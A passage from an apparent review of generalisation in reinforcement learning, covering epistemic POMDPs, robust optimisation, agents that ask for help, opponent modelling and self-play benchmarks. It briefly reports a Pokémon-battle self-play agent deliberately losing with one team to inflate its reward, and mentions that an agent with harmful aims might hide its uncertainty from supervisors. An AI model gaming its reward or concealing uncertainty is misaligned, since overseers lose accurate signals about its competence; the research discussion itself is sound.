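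The map contains the answer, so nothing in this task is hidden in the usual sense. But the robot has too little experience to know how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as a hidden part of the task by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only in part.

Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability, given that data, that M is the true environment. Each episode starts by drawing one M from this distribution. The agent then acts in M without being told which environment it is in. This setup is called the epistemic POMDP because the agent's uncertainty about M comes from a lack of knowledge. In the storm example, M would be the storm rate.

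They prove that a policy's expected test score equals its score in the epistemic POMDP if the beliefs held before training were correct. The policy that generalises best is therefore the best policy for the POMDP. Such policies generally need memory, because every result during the episode is evidence about M. They may also choose actions that would not be best in any single environment. For example, the robot looks through the windows, although in every zoo a robot that can read the map has a quicker way.

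### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a game built from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and guesses what it shows. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again. They trained an agent with DQN, the value-learning method from the Atari comparison. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer for the rest of the episode.

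Two modified versions of the agent scored as well as the original in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked down its list of likely labels. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), an article for a general audience, describes the same failure in mazes, where an agent that runs into a wall keeps trying to go the same way.

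Suppose an agent gives a picture an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. If it has no memory, it must guess each label y with some fixed probability π(y). When y is correct, it makes an average of 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses before guessing y. The average over both labels is lowest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of the label's probability, so the agent should guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time.

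| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt", with a limit of 20 guesses | 4 |
| "Shirt" 80% of the time, "coat" 20% | 1 |
| "Shirt" two-thirds of the time, "coat" one-third | 0.8 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.2 |

Ordinary training doesn't teach the last strategy, because the agent eventually gets every training picture right on its first guess, so it gains nothing from a good second guess.

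The memorised list in rock-paper-scissors has the same weakness. A new move from that opponent matches the recorded one with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375, so the chance of five matches in a row is below 1%. A player that dropped the list at the first mismatch and then always played paper would raise its average from about +0.06 to nearly +0.25. But mismatches never occur when training uses a single recording, so training never rewards this response.

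The right amount of randomness in an agent's actions depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation, so making every action slightly random is not a general remedy. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that ignore that uncertainty can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy.

Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action and rescales these values to sum to 1. The combined policy therefore spreads probability across several actions when the four disagree.

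After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on new levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on Bigfish. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training until it was lower than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. The theory behind LEEP covers only policies without memory, so these results support keeping options open when unsure, while the evidence for changing course after a mistake comes from the guessing game.

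### Practising recovery

An agent also recovers better if it has practised in the situations that follow a mistake. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach another, but in testing it started in a third. One version mostly repeated the best route it had found, with occasional random steps. The other received a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Both solved the training task, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new corner. The researchers chose each version's exploration setting by its test score, so they compared each version at its best.

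A bonus for surprising outcomes would be a poor guide under exogenous randomness, because dice remain surprising however often the agent watches them. Jiang and colleagues' method, EDE, addresses this by training several networks that each predict a whole distribution of returns. Spread within the predictions reflects chance, while disagreement between networks reflects a lack of knowledge, and the agent seeks out only the disagreement. If five networks all predicted storms on 10% of days, the agent would have no reason to investigate the weather, but it would if two predicted 10% and three predicted 20%. EDE was the first method based on value estimates to perform strongly on both Procgen and Crafter, another benchmark with generated worlds.

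Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, start every training episode with a period of pure exploration. Their example of a cross-shaped world shows why visiting seemingly useless places can help. The agent must reach the centre of the cross, and it starts at a different tip in each of four training versions. Each version has its own background colour, so an agent that sees only the best routes could learn to choose its direction by colour. Visiting all four tips in every colour removes that shortcut. The method improved test scores on several benchmarks, mostly tasks that required reaching a certain place. The researchers also found that extra states can make value estimates less accurate, which limits the benefit.

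Human demonstrations can teach searching as well. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), people played Procgen's Maze and Heist with part of the screen masked, and a network learned to imitate them from the full picture. It did better on new levels than a network that had imitated people who saw the whole screen, probably because players who cannot see the whole maze have to look around and turn back, and their recordings show how to do this.

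These methods prepare an agent for more positions, but exploration cannot change exogenous events. However widely the haulage agent explores at a storm rate of 10%, it will not experience a rate of 20% unless the trainers change the simulator.

### Choosing for the worst case

Instead of trying to infer the current storm rate, the agent can choose an action that is acceptable at a range of rates. This approach is distributionally robust optimisation, which Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, compare with other ways of handling uncertain probabilities. The designer specifies a set C of distributions that the events might follow, and the agent picks the action whose worst average result is best:

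max over a of min over P in C of E_P[R(a; ξ)]

Here E_P means the average when events follow distribution P. If C contains every storm rate from 10% to 20%, the pass's worst average is −0.2, so the agent takes the valley road. This caution loses 0.1 a day if the rate stays at 10% and gains 0.5 a day if it rises to 20%, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the higher rate is above 1/6, the same threshold as before.

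A Bayesian method averages over the set instead of looking for the worst member. With equal weight on 10% and 20%, the average rate is 15% and the agent takes the valley road. With 90% of the weight on the lower rate, the average is 11% and it takes the pass. Wang and Wang show that, under mild conditions, each approach amounts to optimising for a single distribution. In this example, the Bayesian agent optimises for the average rate and the worst-case agent for 20%.

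The size of the set largely determines what the agent does. When the only concern is that the estimate comes from limited data, statistics can set the size. If storms occurred on 10% of N recorded days, an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence is

0.1 + 1.645 × 0.3/√N

With 100 days on record, the limit is 14.9%, so a worst-case agent avoids the pass. After about 880 days, the limit falls below 11.7%, and the agent will use the pass.

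If the storm rate itself may change, more data from before the change can make the estimate of the old rate more precise, but it doesn't show how far the new rate will be from the old one. The designer has to choose a range of possible new rates by judgement, perhaps using rates from other decades or nearby regions.

Wang and Wang point out that the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true distribution. If the set is too small, a losing choice can look safe. With an upper limit of 11%, the agent takes the pass and expects to gain at least 0.34 a day, but if the true rate is 20%, it loses 0.2 a day on average.

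A set that is too large makes the agent uselessly cautious. If the set includes a storm every day, the agent never uses the pass, even when the true storm rate is 1% and the pass would earn 0.94 a day. If the valley road could also flood, and the set includes a flood every day, the agent picks the road with the less harmful disaster, regardless of how likely each disaster is.

Decisions that follow one another make it harder to define the worst case. A robust Markov decision process commonly takes it separately at each step:

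V(s) = max over a of min over P in C(s, a) of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the highest average total reward the agent can guarantee from state s, r is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. This formulation is convenient to compute, but it allows the worst-case probabilities to change from step to step even if the real ones don't.

Suppose the firm can also keep its lorry at home and buy a storm contract, which pays 5.8 if there is a storm that day and costs 0.2 if there is not. The contract is worth 6p − 0.2 on average. Using the pass one day and the contract the next earns a total of 0.8 at any fixed storm rate, compared with 0.6 for two days on the valley road. If the set runs from 5% to 20%, the stepwise calculation uses 20% for the pass day and 5% for the contract day, which gives a total of −0.1. It therefore ranks this plan below the valley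 road, even though the plan earns more at every fixed rate. Requiring one rate for the whole episode avoids this mistake but is usually much harder to compute.

### Events that nobody listed

Counting requires a list of possible rates, and hedging requires a set of possible distributions. If the valley road has never flooded, the designer may leave floods out of both. An agent that gives floods a probability of zero will keep it at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor based on the evidence.

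*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that machine learning largely overlooks such events. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can express as probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Before the wheel existed, for example, nobody could have estimated the chance of its invention, because doing so required the idea of a wheel.

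Lehman and colleagues say that reinforcement learning usually assumes an agent will be used in the same environment it trained in. Robust methods relax this assumption, but designers still have to specify what may vary and by how much. Adding noise such as sticky actions does not introduce new kinds of event. They have a similar objection to meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to another. The best strategy in such training is to recognise which familiar kind of task has come up, much as the haulage agent infers which of two storm rates applies.

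The paper contrasts this with biological evolution, which has produced species that thrive in conditions their ancestors never faced. Zebra mussels from Europe spread through the North American Great Lakes in the late 1980s, and people who learned to drive in the United States can manage in Britain. Evolution produces many different organisms, and those that fail die out over time. The paper suggests that researchers could imitate this process.

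The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a neural network can always produce a number, but there is no theoretical reason to trust that number far from the training data. In their example, an agent that has learned to recognise edible mushrooms by size and thickness finds an unknown species whose measurements fall between those of two edible species. The network may rate the mushroom as safe, but the agent would be wiser not to eat it.

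Some policies cope better with surprises in general, which is a good reply to someone who accepts that such uncertainty exists but doubts that anyone can prepare for it. An aircraft that carries extra fuel, for example, has more options in many emergencies, including ones its operator never imagined. But deciding how much fuel to carry still requires weighing the cost against some idea of how likely trouble is.

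The comparison with evolution is weaker, partly because people notice the species that spread in a new place more than those that died out there. Evolution also produces robustness through the failure of many organisms, and a firm that operates a single reservoir or power grid cannot rely on such a process. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the failures of current models change as new models appear, but they doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

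### Recognising the unfamiliar and asking for help

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation can pass the decision to someone else, even if it doesn't know the new probabilities. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that agents should look for signs of changed conditions and, if they find any, ask for help or fall back on something safe. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops finds a vase in the way. Its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so it needs more information.

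Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could improve the decision. Suppose the haulage agent can pay a weather expert to tell it the true storm rate. The answer is worth most when w is 1/6, where it adds about 0.08 points a day, or 2.5 over 30 days. When w is 1%, it adds only 0.15 points over 30 days, because it would almost certainly not change the agent's choice. These figures ignore what the agent could learn by counting storms itself. If the expert cannot predict the weather on a particular day, an agent that asked whenever the next event was uncertain would ask every day and gain nothing.

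Plaut answers several objections. One supervisor cannot attend to an unlimited number of agents, but he argues that in high-stakes work nobody should use agents they cannot at least partly supervise. People may respond slowly, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. An agent with harmful aims might hide its uncertainty. He accepts this, but says asking for help is meant to be part of training an agent to have the right aims, not a way to detect an agent with the wrong ones.

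### What happened in CoinRun

Much of the evidence on whether agents can tell when they need help comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through generated levels to reach a coin. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) first used a simpler task, small grids with one square of deadly lava. Even after training on 1,000 grids, a DQN agent sometimes walked into the lava on new ones. Averaging nine independently trained networks reduced these deaths, and so did adding a classifier to block dangerous moves.

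They then trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of CoinRun levels, which contained between 10 and 200 levels. Letting the five agents vote, or averaging their action preferences, did not significantly reduce the number of falls into lava on new levels. However, the agents' value estimates did help to predict those falls. The researchers combined the mean μ of the five estimates with their standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the agents disagreed:

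U = αμ + βσ

With 10 training levels, including the disagreement improved predictions of whether the agent would die on the next step. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less still with 25 training levels. A warning one step ahead would usually come too late, because an agent in CoinRun falls into the lava several steps after a bad jump and cannot change course in mid-air.

The new levels in that experiment were of the same kind as the training levels. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested an agent on levels that differed from its training levels. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in testing. The agent had learned to run to the right-hand wall and often jumped over the coin on the way. It could ask for help at any step, and a second agent, trained on the changed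 levels, would then choose the action for it.

Asking when the agent was unsure of its action improved the score, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. An anomaly detector, which learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones, did better when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the methods based on action uncertainty and did about as well as the best anomaly detector.

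To measure how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the changed levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The policy given the raw screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked more often without a coin in view (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent did not represent the coin. It could succeed in training by running right, without recognising the coin, so a detector based on what it had learned could not register that the coin had moved.

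This may also explain why the value estimates were more useful in 2019. During training, lava ended the episode with a penalty, so the agents had an incentive to learn what it looked like.

Plaut reports on a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the helper took over for the rest of the episode once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules worked best: asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at each step. More elaborate methods, including ensembles and anomaly detectors, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

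The fixed-probability rule works because levels in which the agent misses the coin last longer. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and 99% by step 500. But Plaut points out that waiting is acceptable only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. The rule would be dangerous if the first mistake were serious.

### Robots and language-model agents

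Researchers also study when an agent should ask for help. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that must decide, in new environments, when to hand over control to an expert. *INSIGHT* (2025) studies robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. Simple thresholds on the model's uncertainty correctly identified whether the robot needed help only about half the time, compared with 80% for a detector trained on labelled examples. The thresholds caught slightly more of the cases where help was needed, but most of their alarms were false. Both accuracy figures come from situations similar to the training data, so they do not show how well either method recognises unfamiliar situations.

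Help that is always correct can make a large difference. In *ENCP* (2026), an agent that follows written directions through buildings asks for help when too many next moves seem plausible, and the simulator always supplies the correct one. The agent reached its goal in 71.2% of episodes without help, 76.9% when it asked on 6.4% of steps and 91.1% when it asked on 32.3%. Because random requests for help produced strong results in CoinRun, these figures alone do not show how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments.

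Language models can follow instructions about when to stop. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues, who gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools and had another language model score the results from 0 to 3. Telling the models exactly when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that the experiment did not include a general safety instruction for comparison, so the option to quit may explain only part of the improvement.

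Training can also improve this judgement. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether language-model agents ask about missing or ambiguous information. Models rewarded in training for asking useful questions in database tasks also got better at asking in software engineering tasks, and vice versa. The paper presents this as evidence that the skill is general, though both kinds of task involve writing code.

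Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that can ask a mentor for help can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if mistakes can be permanent. The main assumptions are that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that it can measure exactly how similar two states are.

The definition of a state matters for agents facing exogenous randomness. If the haulage agent compares only individual days, it will never ask for help when the storm rate doubles, because each stormy day looks like the stormy days in its training. It has to compare how often storms occur over a long period, and it again needs about 130 days to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%.

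## Opponents who play at random and opponents who change

In the haulage example, the chance of a storm is the same whichever road the lorry takes, but an opponent's moves usually depend on what the agent does. The opponent may also change its strategy after seeing how the agent plays. This limits how far recorded games can be reused and how well a good score against one opponent predicts a good score against the next.

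### Replaying the coin flips instead of the moves

Suppose a poker agent has a hopeless hand and bluffs for a pot of 10 chips. It wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses its bet if the opponent calls. The opponent calls a bet of 5 half the time and a bet of 10 a quarter of the time. The small bluff earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 chips on average, and the large bluff earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.

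Now suppose every recorded game contains the small bluff. Someone who replays the recorded replies against a policy that bets 10 will see a call half the time and calculate an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

| Bluff | True average | Replaying recorded moves | Replaying coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 chips | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 chips | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Replaying the opponent's recorded moves ranks the two bluffs in the wrong order. A million more recorded games would not fix this, because the opponent made those moves in response to a different bet.

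The last column uses the earlier method of splitting a random opponent into a fixed strategy and private random numbers. Here the opponent calls the small bet if its random number p is at most 1/2 and the large bet if p is at most 1/4. Testers who have the opponent's program can save these numbers and reuse them to run the program against a new policy. If p was 0.4, the opponent called the small bet in the recorded game but folds to the large bet in the replay. Over many hands, the replays give the correct average result.

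Replaying coin flips is a fair test of a policy's average, but it shows what would have happened in a particular hand only if the testers have the program that the opponent actually used. A different program could call the small bet if p ≤ 1/2 and the large bet if p ≥ 3/4. It would call each bet as often as the first program, so the averages would be the same, but the large bluff would succeed on different hands.

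If the opponent remembers earlier games or learns from them, its program must also start with the same memory. That is harder to arrange when someone else runs the opponent. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial language models and warns that others may not be able to reproduce its exact scores if these models are updated or withdrawn.

Testers who don't have the opponent's program can fit a model of the opponent to recorded games and test the agent against the model. The model is reliable only for situations like those in the records. For example, if the recorded games contain only small bluffs, the model can't reliably predict how often the opponent calls a large one.

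### Three ways the opposition can change

Playing the same opponent again with new random draws tests whether an agent has memorised that opponent's earlier random choices. Playing a different opponent tests whether the agent relies on habits that only the first opponent had. The hardest test is an opponent that searches for the agent's weaknesses, because it studies the agent's strategy before choosing its own.

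In the rock-paper-scissors example, an opponent who worked out that the agent always plays paper would play scissors every time, and the agent's average would drop from +0.25 to −1.

Exploitability measures this last kind of loss. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it as the extra payoff that the best possible counter-strategy gains, compared with what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

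ε(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the opponent's average payoff when it uses strategy σ against the agent's policy π, and v is its payoff under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 and uniform random play has an exploitability of 0.

A computer can calculate the best counter-strategy exactly in a small game, but in a large one, researchers freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. The amount that opponent wins is a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more.

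### What equilibrium play guarantees and what it gives up

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the minimax theorem states that

max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ)

where u is now the agent's average payoff, and both players may mix their moves at random. The common value is the value of the game. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least this value on average against every opponent, including one that knows the strategy exactly or changes its own play halfway through. If the game treats both players alike, or they swap seats equally often, the value is 0 and no opponent can beat the agent in the long run. An agent that is only close to equilibrium loses at most its exploitability.

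The agent therefore needs no experience of an opponent to be safe against it. The guarantee applies to average results, so the agent can still lose a match through bad cards. It also requires two players with opposed interests. With three players, two can gain at the expense of the third. In cooperation, the partners' choices have to match. Driving on the left is an equilibrium if everyone does it, but a driver who learned it at home is unsafe doing it in a country where others drive on the right.

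Equilibrium play is safe, but it may win little from a weak opponent. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock. Caen and colleagues measured a similar effect in Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They computed a near-exact equilibrium and tested it against 12 flawed opponents. The weakest, an extremely aggressive player, had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds (a standard betting unit) per hand. The equilibrium player won only 0.018 big blinds per hand from it, and its results against all 12 opponents lay between −0.05 and +0.04.

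The way Caen and colleagues built these opponents explains why. At an equilibrium, a player mixes two actions only if both earn the same against the other side's equilibrium strategy. They changed how often the opponents chose each action only where the equilibrium mixes actions, so the changes should not reduce the opponents' expected winnings against an equilibrium player. The small wins and losses look like sampling noise around zero. An opponent that folded an unbeatable hand would lose money even to an equilibrium player, so the experiment shows equilibrium play at its least profitable.

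An agent can also settle somewhere in between. Suppose it plays paper with probability q and otherwise picks uniformly at random. Against the original rock-paper-scissors opponent, it averages 0.25q, and against an opponent that exploits it, it loses q. If c is the chance of facing the exploiter, the average is

(1 − c) × 0.25q − c × q

which is positive only if c is below 20%. Within this family of mixtures, the agent should therefore always play paper when c is lower than that, and play uniformly when it is higher. To do better, it has to find out which opponent it is facing.

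### Working out the opponent during play

StratFormer, the agent that Caen and colleagues built, tries to do this in Leduc Hold'em. It is a transformer that reads the history of play, together with running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. In the first phase of training, equilibrium play supplies the agent's actions while the network learns to predict the opponent's. In the second phase, the network learns from two targets, the equilibrium strategy and the best counter to the current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium target is

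λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability. Against opponents with ε of 0.40 or more, the agent learns only the counter-strategy.

The researchers tested the agent against each opponent in three trials of 3,000 hands. The agent and the equilibrium player received the same cards, and the opponents responded live to each of them, which avoids the error in the bluffing example. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per hand.

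| Opponent | Exploitability | Equilibrium player | StratFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.037 | −0.086 |
| Passive, mild | 0.15 | +0.041 | −0.016 |
| Calls too often, mild | 0.23 | +0.006 | −0.165 |
| Calls too often, strong | 0.53 | +0.006 | +0.019 |
| Loose and aggressive, strong | 0.60 | +0.027 | +0.220 |
| Extremely aggressive, strong | 1.26 | +0.018 | +0.839 |

StratFormer did better than the equilibrium player against 8 of the 12 flawed opponents, and its average gain over all 12 was 0.106. Most of that came from the extremely aggressive opponent, and the average gain against the other 11 was 0.041. According to the paper's text, six of the gains are statistically significant, but the intervals in its results table support seven. Those intervals are too narrow because they use a multiplier of 1.96, when the usual multiplier for three trials is 4.3. With 4.3, five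 gains are significant.

The loss to the mild over-caller remains significant too. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds. The training rule may have contributed, because at an exploitability of 0.23 it puts only 15% of the weight on equilibrium play. The agent then deviates far from safe play for a small possible gain, and it loses heavily whenever it misreads the opponent.

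The StratFormer paper describes its agent as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it lost only 0.05 more per hand than the equilibrium player did when both faced an equilibrium opponent. This is a weak test of safety, because an equilibrium player does not try to exploit mistakes. The extremely aggressive player lost just 0.018 to the same kind of opponent, though a good counter-strategy could win 1.26 from it. Testing StratFormer's safety would require an opponent trained against it.

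Language-model agents can adapt without retraining by keeping notes. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, MemoPilot, to write such notes for a second model, which plays the games and never changes. After each game, MemoPilot revises its guesses about the opponent and its advice for the next game. The opponents are copies of a language model that follow different written strategies.

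In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a game has six rounds and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. Over five games against one opponent, the player averaged 0.43 per game without notes and 3.28 with MemoPilot. In limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the player lost 1.36 chips per game without notes and won 2.03 with MemoPilot.

They then had the player face one opponent for five games and a different one for the next five, keeping its notes throughout. These are the average scores against the second opponent:

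| Before meeting the second opponent | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| No games | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five games against another opponent | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five games against the same opponent | 5.22 | 3.58 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player did worse with notes about a different opponent than with no notes. The counter to one opponent's habit may be the wrong reply to another's. In poker, such notes helped, and the player did almost as well as if it had already met the new opponent. Some lessons about poker probably apply to many players, especially when all of them are the same language model with different instructions.

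More frequent changes reduced the benefit. In a separate poker test, the average was 1.76 when the opponent switched every five games and 1.21 when it switched every two. Against an opponent that kept its own notes, it was 1.25. The figures of 3.26 and 1.76 both involve a switch after five games and are hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Cai and colleagues report that the notes go out of date when an opponent deliberately reverses its behaviour after the agent has settled on a counter-strategy. Like the haulage agent counting storms, MemoPilot needs time to gather evidence, so it is slow to detect a real change.

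A player must also know how to exploit its opponent's strategy. When the researchers gave the player only a correct description of that strategy, it averaged 0.75 in rock-paper-scissors and lost 0.48 chips per game in poker. Instructions on how to beat the strategy, written by experienced human players, raised these results to 1.00 and a gain of 1.08 chips per game. StratFormer's loss to the over-caller may have a similar cause, since Caen and colleagues conclude that predicting an opponent well does not guarantee a good response.

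### Fixed opponents, self-play and pools

Most games are too large for developers to compute an exact equilibrium, so they train the agent against chosen opponents and hope it becomes hard to beat. The simplest choice is one fixed opponent. The agent then learns the best reply to it, including any gamble that works only because of that opponent's flaws, such as the unblocked column in the Connect Four example.

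In self-play, the agent trains against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. But each new version may beat the one before without being any harder to exploit than the first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that favours paper may be replaced by one that favours scissors, then rock, then paper again.

Keeping a pool of earlier versions reduces this problem. In fictitious play, the agent trains against a uniform mix of its earlier versions. If equal numbers of them play rock, paper and scissors, no single move beats the mix. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the mix approaches an equilibrium if each new version is a best reply to it. The double oracle method also keeps a pool, but it trains each new version against the mix that would be an equilibrium if the strategies in the pool were the only ones.

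These guarantees apply to the mix as a whole, not to its latest member. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix can be safe even if its latest member is "always scissors", which anyone can beat by playing rock.

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) shows how self-play can fail without any sign of it in the training scores. Two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid, and each colours the squares it visits. Instead of moving, an agent can lock its current square so that the other cannot take it. The agent with more squares after 250 steps wins. The rules involve no chance, and two players who move at random each win about half the games.

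After training for 84,000 episodes, the first agent won only 26.8% of games against an opponent that moved at random. Singh traced this result to five implementation errors, so it is not good evidence about self-play. For example, the reward for locking squares accumulated at every step until it outweighed everything else, and winning the game earned no reward.

With those errors fixed, an agent won 73.5% of games against random play after 8,000 episodes but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, as happens whenever two agents improve or get worse together. Singh concludes that each agent had specialised in beating the other.

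The proposed remedy was to replace the partner with a random player in 20% of training episodes. Ten agents trained this way won an average of 77.1% of games against random play, with individual results from 55.7% to 93.9%. Since they had also trained against random play, the result shows that an agent keeps its ability against an opponent it continues to practise with, but not how it would do against an unfamiliar one. The collapse to 21.6% comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often self-play would fail like this.

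Although Singh describes the specialised pair as having reached an equilibrium, they can't have reached one if the game is scored as players would score it, by wins and losses. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium strategy would do at least as well as any opponent on average, and an agent that wins only 21.6% of its games against random moves is far from playing one. Part of the explanation may be that training also rewarded territory and locks, so the agents weren't playing a purely zero-sum game.

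Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had better results with self-play in *MARSHAL*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They then tested it on three more complex games it had not trained on: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and a larger version of Hanabi. In the competitive games, the opponents used tree search or an equilibrium strategy. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in the larger Hanabi.

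Several differences may explain why self-play helped here but hurt in Singh's game. Yuan and colleagues started from a model that could already reason about games in words, whereas Singh's networks were trained from scratch. They used a single model for every player in three games, while Singh's two networks faced only each other in one game. They also measured improvement over the model before self-play, and a model can improve by that measure and still be easy to beat. In Hanabi the model partnered with itself, so its score there does not show how well it would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

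### More variety, less mastery

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares self-play, fictitious play and double oracle in competitive Pokémon battles. Each player brings a team of six creatures and uses four. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and chance affects the damage and side effects of each move. The paper estimates about 10^139 possible teams, and the best strategy depends heavily on both players' teams.

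The agents trained on 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams, starting either from scratch or from a network that had learned to imitate human players. Starting from the imitation network usually helped. None of the three training methods was clearly best, although fictitious play was the most consistent. With a single team, three of the agents beat one another in a cycle. Fictitious play from scratch beat the version that started from the imitation network by 83 games to 17, that version beat double oracle by 83 to 17, and double oracle beat fictitious play from scratch by 62 to 38. A ranking based on games against only one of these opponents would therefore be misleading.

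The researchers then took the best agent for each number of teams and had these four agents play each other. The table shows how many of 100 games were won by the agent trained on 30 teams.

| Opponent trained on | Teams familiar to all agents | New teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 team | 8 | 67 |
| 3 teams | 18 | 67 |
| 10 teams | 40 | 45 |

Training with more teams made agents play better with unfamiliar teams but worse with familiar ones. For the same amount of training, an agent with 30 teams gets less practice with each, which probably explains part of the loss. The benefit also levelled off, as the 30-team agent did no better with unfamiliar teams than the 10-team agent. The ten-game difference between them could easily be chance.

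In self-play, when the researchers did not let both sides have the same team, the agent sometimes learned to lose on purpose with one team so that it could win with the other. Because it controlled both sides, this raised its reward without making it a better player.

### Opponents left out of training

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested strategies against unfamiliar opponents in a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats. Each strategy is a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far, and the computer keeps those that score well against a set of opponents.

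Two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, used a fixed set of opponents. The researchers' own system, FAMOU, added its best programs to the set as it found them and gave more weight to whichever opponent was hardest to beat. All three started from the same four handwritten strategies and ran for 400 rounds. The win rates below are averages over three runs with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

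| System | Five opponents used in training | Five new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve looks like the best system by its score on familiar opponents. The gap within each row partly reflects how strong the two groups of opponents are, but all three systems faced the same ten opponents, so comparing the rows is still informative. FAMOU's strategy also won the hardware round-robin at a 2026 competition and came third in the simulated event.

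It is less clear that the growing set of opponents caused the improvement. FAMOU also used more computing power per round and checked promising programs over 20 games per opponent. Scores from only three games were almost unrelated to scores from 20 to 40 games (a rank correlation of 0.11), so choosing programs by their three-game scores mostly selects for luck. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, removing the longer check lowered the combined score by 26%, while returning to a fixed set of opponents lowered it by 14%. They ran each variant only once.

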